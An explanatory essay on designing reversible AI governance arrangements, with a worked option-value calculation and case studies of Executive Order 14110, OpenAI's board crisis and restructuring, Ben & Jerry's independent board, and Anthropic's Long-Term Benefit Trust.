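# Building reversibility into AI governance arrangements in advance

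## What makes a governance decision reversible

AI governance consists of the laws, company rules and institutions that determine who may build AI systems, how developers release them and what other people may do with them. People usually have to draft these arrangements before anyone knows how the systems will turn out, so some have built in a way to undo their decisions. A legislature can attach a sunset clause to a law, so that it lapses on a set date unless renewed. A developer can keep a model on its own computers and let people use it only through a service that the developer can close, an approach called structured access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect directors who could correct the company's course.

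A decision is reversible if somebody with authority can undo it in time and without unbearable expense or disruption. Each of these conditions can fail on its own. Once a developer has published a model's trained parameters (open weights), nobody has authority over the copies that people have downloaded. A court may have the authority to strike down a bad rule but not decide the case until three years after the damage. A government may be free to shut down a system immediately but find that its tax office can no longer work without it. Reversal also affects only what happens next, so withdrawing a system's permit does nothing for the people the system has already hurt.

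### The five parts of a reversal mechanism

A reversal mechanism is a rule or power, set up in advance, that allows somebody to undo an arrangement or decision. It has five parts. The trigger is the date, event or finding that activates the mechanism. The decider is the person or body who then chooses whether to undo the arrangement or decision. The default is whether the arrangement continues or lapses if nobody acts. Information is what the decider knows about how the arrangement is working, and who provides that knowledge. The burden of undoing includes money, disruption and the loss of whatever people have come to rely on.

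Suppose a hospital board allows an AI system to decide the order in which radiologists read scans. The system should put urgent scans first, but the board fears that it may delay some of them, so the board writes a reversal mechanism into its permission. Each month a radiologist, without the vendor's involvement, checks 300 past scans and counts the urgent ones that waited more than an hour. Five such cases in a month trigger a decision by the medical director, who can switch the system off the same day. If the director does nothing for a week, the permission lapses by default and the system goes off. To make switching back easier, the hospital keeps paying for its old queueing software and trains new staff to use it.

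A fault in any one part can prevent a reversal. Without the monthly check, nobody counts the delayed scans, so nothing triggers a reversal. If the decision belongs to a manager whose bonus depends on how many scans the department completes, that manager may see the count and do nothing. If the hospital cancels the old software to save money, even a well-informed director with full authority faces weeks of chaos in switching back and will probably look for a reason to wait.

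The default deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it determines who has to act. If an arrangement lapses unless renewed, its supporters must find the time, votes and arguments to keep it, whereas if it continues unless ended, that burden falls on its opponents. If a busy director never opens the monthly email, the arrangement is more likely to end under the first rule and to continue under the second.

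### Why the mechanism has to come early

The classic argument for planning how to reverse a decision in advance, rather than waiting until the board sees trouble, comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British historian of science. Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. His own example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see the harm, but they had cities, jobs and habits built around cars.

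Both halves of the dilemma arise because people learn about a technology by using it, and come to depend on it as they do. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects show only when people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic and social life. In the hospital, the board would learn a good deal about delayed scans from three years of running the system. Over the same three years, the department might hire fewer people, and the booking office might rebuild its own software around the new queue.

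Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem, and proposed choosing decisions that are easy to correct. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage, which they can repair quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), explain that this requires a decision-maker to consider the cost of the error, the cost of the remedy and the time the response takes. Where nobody can know the cost of the remedy in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, and many small units over a few large ones. He also named forces besides entrenchment that make correction harder. Competition narrows the options people take seriously, experts grow attached to the technology they advise on, and large, capital-intensive projects take a long time to build and change.

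This account covers information and the difficulty of undoing a decision very well, but has much less on who decides. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have influence, but never explained how to identify them beforehand or how they would prevail against stronger parties. That gap is large in AI governance because the party best placed to reverse a decision is often the one that gains most from leaving it alone.

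Croy raises a different objection. Correctability costs money, because somebody has to pay for monitoring, spare capacity and slower progress, and it is hard to know how much of it a developer or a government should buy. Nobody in 1908 could have priced the monitoring of exhaust fumes, since the means of monitoring did not exist. If the future is as hard to predict as Collingridge claimed, the value of being able to reverse a decision is hard to predict too, and the mistakes that do occur may be rare or trivial. Croy still concludes that ignorance comes in degrees (the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of a car in 1908) and that at least some of the options under development at any time should be correctable. That seems right, but it also means that anyone who argues for a reversal mechanism should give at least a rough estimate of what it is worth.

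### What a way back is worth

Economists had studied the same question in decisions about developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a decision to develop a natural area when development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain. An owner who waits may learn more before deciding whether to build, and loses that chance by building now. Waiting therefore has a value that an ordinary sum of expected costs and benefits leaves out, even for an owner who is indifferent to risk. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Economists who study business investment developed a related idea, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option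 Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two are related.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher's original argument relies on information arriving over time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Collingridge assumed nearly the opposite, that people learn what a technology does by using it. If he is right about a given AI system, a government that only waits gives up the system's benefits and learns little, so it would do better to go ahead in a way it can undo.

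A small calculation shows how much better. Take an arrangement that turns out good with probability 0.6 and then gains 100, in whatever unit one likes. With probability 0.4 it turns out bad and loses 120. Its expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

If the people in charge could wait without losing anything and learn which case they were in, they would adopt the arrangement only when it was good, and the expected value would be 0.6 × 100 = 60. This is 48 more than the expected value of committing now, and that difference is the quasi-option value of waiting. If they would learn nothing by waiting, the other way to gain those 48 units is a reversal mechanism.

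Let undoing the arrangement cost 10 and leave nothing else, neither gain nor loss. When the arrangement is bad, the mechanism works with probability q, and people lose 10 instead of 120. When it is good, somebody wrongly uses the mechanism with probability r, and people lose 10 instead of gaining 100. The expected value becomes

0.6 × [100 − 110r] + 0.4 × [−120 + 110q] = 12 + 44q − 66r.

The mechanism is worth having only if 44q is greater than 66r, that is, if q exceeds 1.5r.

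| How the mechanism behaves | q | r | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever uses it | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| It works perfectly | 1 | 0 | 56 |
| It works well, with some wrongful use | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45 |
| It catches most mistakes but often removes good arrangements | 0.9 | 0.6 | 12 |
| It goes off at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Somebody always uses it | 1 | 1 | −10 |

A perfect mechanism falls 4 units short of perfect foresight, which is the expected loss from undoing the arrangement (0.4 × 10). A mechanism that is equally likely to reverse good and bad arrangements is worse than none, even though it removes half of the mistakes. The figure of 1.5 comes from the arrangement being one and a half times as likely to be good as bad. Only these odds matter in this example because the stake is 110 either way.

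If delay lets a decision become entrenched, and the cost of undoing it rises from 10 to 60, the expected value becomes 12 + 24q − 96r, so the mechanism helps only if q exceeds 4r. At a cost of 120, even the best possible mechanism saves nothing. Croy's objection still applies, since a regulator won't have figures like 0.6 and 120. But the result gives a drafter a specific quantity to estimate: how much more likely the mechanism is to fire when it should than when it should not.

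In the formula, q and r can be set separately, but in practice they tend to move together. A lower trigger threshold catches more bad arrangements but also more good ones. If arrangements lapse by default, bad ones end without anyone's effort, but so do good ones that their supporters forget to renew. Making reversal quick and easy encourages people to undo both kinds. Better information is the main exception, because it can raise q and lower r at once. For the hospital, that makes the monthly check of 300 scans more worthwhile than a bigger off switch.

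### The two-sided problem

A mechanism that lets people undo a mistake also lets them undo a good safeguard. The hospital board may have a second rule that a radiologist must look at every scan the AI system marks as harmless. If the director can drop the first arrangement in a day, he may be able to drop this one just as quickly when staff are short. Easy reversal is harder to justify when the arrangement guards against a very serious harm. If the gain in the good case is 1,000 instead of 100 and everything else stays the same, q must be almost fourteen times r for easy reversal to be worthwhile. Even a mechanism that removes every bad arrangement would then have to remove fewer than about 7 in 100 good ones.

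One example from US federal policy is Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. He described it as the "most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect the public from AI's potential dangers, as quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Biden based the order's testing and reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, on who held the model weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained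 mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives Order 14110 one line in a list of 78 orders and memoranda. In the opening section, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI. In a later section, he told two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The duty therefore ended in a day, but officials still had to review the work that agencies had done under it.

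The mechanism was about as loose as possible on all five parts. The sitting president alone could undo the order with a signature, without waiting for a date or a finding. He needed no evidence about how the order had worked. The order continued by default, but that protects an order only while no sitting president objects to it.

Restoring what was revoked took longer, and only part of it came back. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns advanced AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds some of its tasks similar to those in the revoked Order 14110. But the new review of models is voluntary, whereas Order 14110 required large developers to submit reports. Developers may now give the government 30 days to examine a new system before they release it to other trusted partners. According to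 Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an earlier outline had allowed 90 days, and the signed text rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

People who saw Order 14110 as a burden on American industry will count its revocation as the mechanism working (q), while people who saw the order as protection will count it as wrongful use (r). The formula cannot settle this disagreement, because it works only if somebody knows which arrangements are good. This is a reason to define the trigger in observable terms before anybody knows which side the count will favour, as the hospital board did with its five delayed scans.

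Another possible response is to make safeguards harder to undo, for instance by putting the reporting duty into a statute. This would lower both r and q, and a bad statute can remain in force after no one remembers why it passed.

### Why the powerful obey a rule that binds them

Any such hardening assumes that people with the power to override a rule will refrain from doing so. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why they ever do in the case of constitutions. Why, for example, would a popular president accept a legal limit on a war that he and most of the country believe to be necessary? Unlike Ulysses, who was tied to a mast when he heard the Sirens, a political community is bound only by its own rules, which it can rewrite. Saying that courts will enforce the rules leaves unexplained why armed and wealthy people listen to judges. The same problem can arise when an AI company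 sets up an independent board to restrain it.

In the successful cases that Levinson reviews, those in power handed part of a decision to somebody else, such as a court, a central bank or a wider electorate. He holds that such a transfer works only under two conditions. The new deciders must have interests that point towards the commitment, and the arrangement that gives them their power must itself be stable. Scholars, he complains, have mostly assumed the second condition. He collects several explanations of how it can come about:

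- Coordination: the parties disagree about what the rule should be, but each prefers a settled rule to an endless fight over it.
- Repeat play and reputation: a party that keeps to the rule now can expect others to keep to it later, and to go on dealing with it.
- Specific investments: people build skills, relationships and organisations around an arrangement and would lose them if it went.
- Political feedback: the arrangement gives money or power to people who then defend it, as voters do with their right to vote.
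- Habit: after long enough, people stop thinking of the arrangement as something they could change.

Levinson also explains why a decision-making body may outlast any single policy. Such a body will decide many questions, and nobody can be sure in advance who will win them. A party that loses one decision therefore has some reason to keep the body, because it may win later ones. The obvious loser from a single policy has no such reason to keep that policy.

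Chafetz replies in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment* that this account leaves out morality, because some people obey out of a belief that they ought to be ruled by the community's judgement of the public good. The two explanations are compatible, and an arrangement that draws on both is presumably safer than one that relies on either alone.

Most of these supports take time to develop. When the Federalist Party lost power in the United States, it tried to keep some power through judges it had appointed under the new Judiciary Act of 1801. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans promptly repealed the Act and began to impeach Federalist judges. Order 14110 was also new when it was revoked, and because it was a policy rather than a body, parties had no prospect of winning it over later. The reporting duty was a burden on developers, while the public that stood to benefit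 was large and unorganised, so it is hard to see who would have fought to keep it.

These supports also do not favour good arrangements over bad ones. Levinson observes that officials, parties and interest groups often want to lock in their preferences against later majorities, and that such power grabs are hard to distinguish from a community's legitimate commitments to itself. One of his examples of political feedback is the American tax deduction for mortgage interest, which homeowners and lenders defend very successfully because they benefit from it.

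## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its power to dismiss the chief executive

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later they reinstated him, and most of them left the board. OpenAI had put these directors in charge so that people with no duty to its investors could correct the company's course. The case bears directly on Levinson's question of why people with money and influence would obey a body whose authority rests only on a rule.

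### The power as written

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its articles commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) "benefits all of humanity", as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest lawyers. As in other nonprofits, the directors chose their own successors, so no shareholder could vote them out.

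Donations did not cover the cost of the research. In 2019 the board moved the business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and came to own 49% of the subsidiary.

The nonprofit's directors kept full control of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. As TIME explains, they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, the subsidiary's operating agreement put the charitable mission above the directors' other duties. The company warned every investor in writing that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes the warning and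 gives the fullest recent account of how the arrangement worked and failed.

The board's power to dismiss the chief executive followed from its control of the company. A majority of the directors could use this power whenever they thought the mission required it, without waiting for a set date or making a particular finding. Unless they acted, Sam Altman would remain chief executive. The directors depended heavily for information on the executives they were supposed to supervise, and they reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. The company, which had 770 employees and was valued at more than $80 billion, would bear the burden of Altman's removal.

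### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. At noon Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman, who was not on the call, resigned in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

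In a public explanation a few lines long, the board wrote that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him, but it gave no example. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. That day, Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI and with Murati while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

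The directors held out over the weekend. On 19 November they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was the "only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, "together with colleagues", to lead a new AI research team. On 20 November, by Fried and Reiter's count, 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter saying that they would leave for Microsoft, which they wrote had assured them of jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

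The employees also had money at stake. Many held equity, and the dismissal put in doubt a purchase of employees' shares that Thrive had been preparing to lead.

On 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and two new directors joined D'Angelo. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

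### Why the dismissal did not hold

The directors used their power badly. A board that removes a popular chief executive has to persuade the people who will work for his successor, but this one gave OpenAI's staff only a single vague accusation. It also picked an interim chief executive who turned against the dismissal within three days.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. They had moved quickly, without warning key people or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the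 pace of development. Fried and Reiter, relying on press reports, think that safety was at least part of the reason. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, although directors who distrust a chief executive also cannot rely on what he tells them about safety.

Better preparation would probably have helped the board. Microsoft's first public response was to back Murati, and when employees sent their letter three days after the dismissal, the board had still given no example of what Altman had concealed. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026, Fortune) reports that former directors have since testified in court that he misled them. If they had presented that evidence on the first day, some employees might have hesitated to sign. But investors began pressing for Altman's return within a day, and a well-explained dismissal would have threatened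 their money just as much.

This points to a fault in the design. On paper the directors could have ordered something smaller, such as delaying a product, but they would have relied on Altman and his managers to carry out the order and report back. OpenAI also paid its staff partly in equity, so the employees it most needed gained when it grew and sold more. This is Levinson's political feedback, except that the defenders supported the chief executive instead of the board. The board's power was meant to benefit all of humanity, who were not represented in the negotiations.

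Fried and Reiter, by contrast, think the board was too free, because its members answered to nobody and lost nothing if the company collapsed. They doubt that investor-appointed directors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right, but such directors might have kept Altman however strong the evidence against him, and OpenAI had created the nonprofit board to avoid that.

It may also be that no legal power could have remained effective once 91% of the staff threatened to leave. The directors never lost their legal authority. They used it again on the third day to appoint Shear, and no court overruled them. But California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable, so the board could not have stopped employees from joining Microsoft, which had money, computers and, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), rights to OpenAI's intellectual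 property short of AGI. The board risked keeping legal control of a company with almost no employees.

Still, nobody carried out the threat. Signing a letter is far easier than changing jobs, and employees who hoped to sell their shares needed OpenAI to survive. If the directors had refused again, some of the 700 would surely have stayed, though nobody knows how many.

The threat was strong because almost everyone joined it, and the board's silence largely explains why they did. If the directors had presented a documented case, they might have faced a divided staff and kept a working company. Even then, they would have been fighting employees who held valuable shares, and a rich partner ready to hire them. The design made any dismissal very damaging, and the board's handling of this one increased the damage beyond what the directors were willing to accept.

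### The case that the reversal was a sound correction

Altman's return may have been a second correction, this time of a mistake by the board, rather than the failure of the mechanism that this account has so far described. The board's power was itself open to abuse, and the directors had used it without hearing Altman or giving reasons that anyone could check. Nine in ten employees, who knew the company from the inside, thought the decision was wrong, and one of the four directors behind it came to agree.

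The better argument for reinstating Altman is that if the directors had refused and the staff had left, much the same people would have built much the same systems at Microsoft, an ordinary company with no nonprofit board above it. Humanity would have been no safer, and the charity would have lost most of what it owned. A director who cared only about the mission could therefore have voted for his return.

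But this argument shows only that giving way was prudent once the threat existed, and it would apply equally if every charge against Altman were true. The employees' near-unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they had seen no more of the board's reasons than the public had, and many stood to lose a great deal of money.

The consequences of the dismissal are also open to dispute. Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", because Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and researchers left. Sutskever and Murati both went on to found competing companies, neither of which has a board of this kind. Toner and McCauley have also pointed to the departure of senior safety staff after Altman's return. Fried and Reiter claim only that the crisis may have caused or hastened Sutskever's and Murati's exits. Researchers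 leave AI companies for many reasons, and the two might have left anyway.

If the board was right about Altman, his return wrongly reversed a good decision, but if it was wrong, his return repaired the damage in only five days. The dispute resembles the one over Order 14110, except that publishing the evidence could have settled much of this one.

### The independent board of Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. They argue that these two and Anthropic are the only companies to have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians who may override those investors for the sake of a conflicting mission. At Anthropic, a supermajority of shareholders can remove the guardians. Besides critics' usual worry that such guardians will be too weak, Fried and Reiter warn that they may do too much and cause what the paper calls "double trouble",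 harming investors and bringing about the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an eleven-member board in place. Nine members chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged harmful to that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

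For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. It also released flavours in support of progressive causes and directed money to charity.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract after 2022. Its board wanted to end sales in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders, but Israeli law forbade the licensee to sell in Israel while refusing customers in that territory. At least six US states sold or decided to sell their holdings in Unilever, the parent company of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value over a short period, but the boycott cannot account for all of that loss because Unilever also published disappointing results at the time.

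In June 2022, Unilever bypassed the board by settling a lawsuit in which it gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names indefinitely. The board sued, and its suit ended in a settlement that included two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups and a promise to buy Palestinian almonds. The parties were soon back in court over how Unilever had carried out that second settlement.

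In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner added a nine-year term limit to Ben & Jerry's bylaws that also counted past service, which removed the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. That left two members, both appointed by the owner's side. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

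The board's powers achieved a good deal in small, private disputes but almost nothing in the dispute that mattered most to it. Fried and Reiter may be too harsh in treating the whole arrangement as a failure. A study based on the public record will tend to miss the successes, because a guardian who quietly talks an owner out of a bad plan leaves little public trace, while a public fight leaves lawsuits and news reports. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The sample of three companies, one of them still untested, is better evidence for a warning than for a general rule.

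The comparison helps explain why the OpenAI board lost. Its directors had full legal control of the business, while those at Ben & Jerry's had authority over only a few subjects. Both boards lost in much the same way, because the other side could move what the board was protecting somewhere else. Unilever did this with trademark rights, and OpenAI's staff threatened to do it with their skills. The threatened mass departure therefore looks like one form of a more general weakness, which is that power over a company is worth little if somebody else can move the valuable part of the company out of reach.

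### What replaced the old structure in October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to weaken the nonprofit's role. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would hold a large but non-controlling stake. New funding from the Japanese investor SoftBank appears to have depended on removing the cap on profits. The nonprofit needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. After talks with both, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in May that the nonprofit would stay in control.

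The company completed the change on 28 October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation owns 26% of the business, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and current and former staff hold the remaining 47%. Profits no longer have a cap.

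OpenAI says that the Foundation will receive significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could tempt the Foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove any of them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation can immediately replace anyone they remove. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. On everything else, they balance the mission, profits and the interests of other people the company affects. Fried and Reiter point out that Delaware law gives directors no guidance on how to strike this balance, which leaves them wide discretion.

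The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that it can do so even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. The chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive. The committee's other powers depend partly on a board resolution of September 2024 that OpenAI has not published.

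OpenAI's written agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out much of the enforcement. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar commitments as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

| Term | Who can enforce it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and removes directors | The Foundation's board; the attorneys general, if that board neglects its duty to the mission | The Foundation consents, after giving California 21 days' notice; or it gives up its special voting shares |
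| Only the mission counts on safety and security | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general | The company amends its charter with the Foundation's written approval; a change to the mission also requires 21 days' notice to California |
| Safety committee can halt a release | The committee, under a contract between the Foundation and the company; the attorneys general, if it fails in its duty | The Foundation gives California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority |
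| The agreement with California as a whole | Either party, in San Francisco Superior Court | Both parties must consent in writing to end it |

Members of the public cannot enforce any of this. Shareholders with at least 2% of a privately held public benefit corporation can sue over how directors balance their duties, but the directors will win if they were informed and disinterested and a sensible person could have approved the decision. Enforcement on the public's behalf therefore falls to two state attorneys general. They can question OpenAI's leaders at regular meetings, and Bonta's office can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine major changes. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will always have the staff, the will or the political strength to act.

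The most serious gap is that the agreement lets the Foundation's own board give up the special voting shares, known as Class N, on which the Foundation's control of the company depends. California would receive notice of a change of control but has no express right to forbid one, so to block it the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the directors had betrayed the mission. Nearly all those directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI promised that by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board.

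Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the directors' attempt to do so in November 2023, though its failure tends to support his conclusion. Not For Private Gain is more positive and considers the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal, though a clear step down from the nonprofit's earlier control of management.

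If the safety committee stops a single release, the chief executive keeps his job and employees keep their shares, so they have far less reason to walk out than they did after the dismissal. A halt is also easier to undo if the committee turns out to be wrong. But a long halt to the company's main product could still provoke the same revolt, and nothing in the terms would keep the staff from leaving. The committee will also need its own people to test what the company tells it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors cannot keep up with thousands of engineers.

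Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis soon. OpenAI presumably chose the new directors partly because they would behave differently from the old ones, and rivals have caught up, so slowing OpenAI alone would bring the public less benefit. They expect the risk to grow over decades, as unfamiliar people inherit the same powers.

The structure has already been the background to one trial. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding agreement, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. A stock market listing may put more pressure on the 2025 terms. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that if investors balked at OpenAI's structure, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify those terms. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement alone, but attorneys general are elected, and a later one could agree to end it.

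## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the 2026 listing

During the OpenAI board's fight over Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and customers of Anthropic repeatedly asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told TIME that it could not. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they had chosen a different form of oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors but does not run the company. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or abolish the Trust over the trustees' objections.

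Anthropic had two reversal mechanisms. The trust let outsiders correct the company by changing its board, and an override clause let shareholders correct the trust. Shareholders had some claim to protection against foolish trustees, but the trustees would have little real power if shareholders could easily use the clause.

### The design of 2023

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021, so its directors can put safety ahead of profit with less fear of shareholder lawsuits. Israel calls this "a flexibility, not a mandate", because he knows of no way for the public to sue directors who put profit first. Ordinarily, shareholders alone would also choose those directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this leaves out people the company may harm who have no contract with it. Unlike a customer, a bystander to an AI catastrophe cannot bargain for better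 terms.

Anthropic's founders planned early for a body like the Trust, and the company's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, lawyers and governance scholars looked for weaknesses in the plan, and the committee became a trust.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman described the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum in October 2023. Because they were Anthropic's outside counsel, they knew the trust's terms well but were not neutral about them.

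Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose. An ordinary trust holds property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The trust's purpose, like Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Because humanity cannot sue to enforce the trust, the trust agreement gives that power to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

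The design called for five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. After that, the trustees were to choose their own successors, as the directors of many nonprofit hospitals do. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, but Morley and colleagues don't mention any power to veto the choice. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the others must decide each year whether to keep that person.

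The trust's power over the company comes from the Class T share, which only the trust may hold. The share has almost no investment value, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. That number was to rise from one of the five directors to two and then three, a majority. The last step would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. A reader quoted this definition in a comment under the copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The fundraising condition was met first, and in May 2024 TIME reported that the trust would gain its second seat that July and its third in November.

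Morley and colleagues explain the design as an attempt to commit the company to safety while still letting investors make money. The founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful and that laws did not yet restrain the companies building it. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales, which helps explain why they did not follow OpenAI in handing control to a charity.

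Anthropic gave two reasons for raising the trust's power in steps. The first was that a young company works better with few people to consult, and its effects on the public are still small. The second was that the steps left time to fix an untried structure before it mattered most. Collingridge would probably have approved, since the founders expected to get some of the design wrong and made it easiest to change at the beginning. But they also planned for it to become harder to change later.

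### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, confirms that they can act on him only through the directors they elect. The 2023 design also gives them no direct power to stop a model's release, set a budget or block a sale of the company. Anthropic said it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that their concern would be extreme events and long-range questions.

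Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model without adequate tests for catastrophic risk. They can first raise their concerns with the board and management. If management goes ahead anyway, they can ask the directors they elected to vote against the release. If those directors refuse, the trustees can remove them, but would then have to find willing replacements and wait for them to learn enough to act. Only then could the board order a halt or appoint another chief executive, and the model might already have been on sale for weeks.

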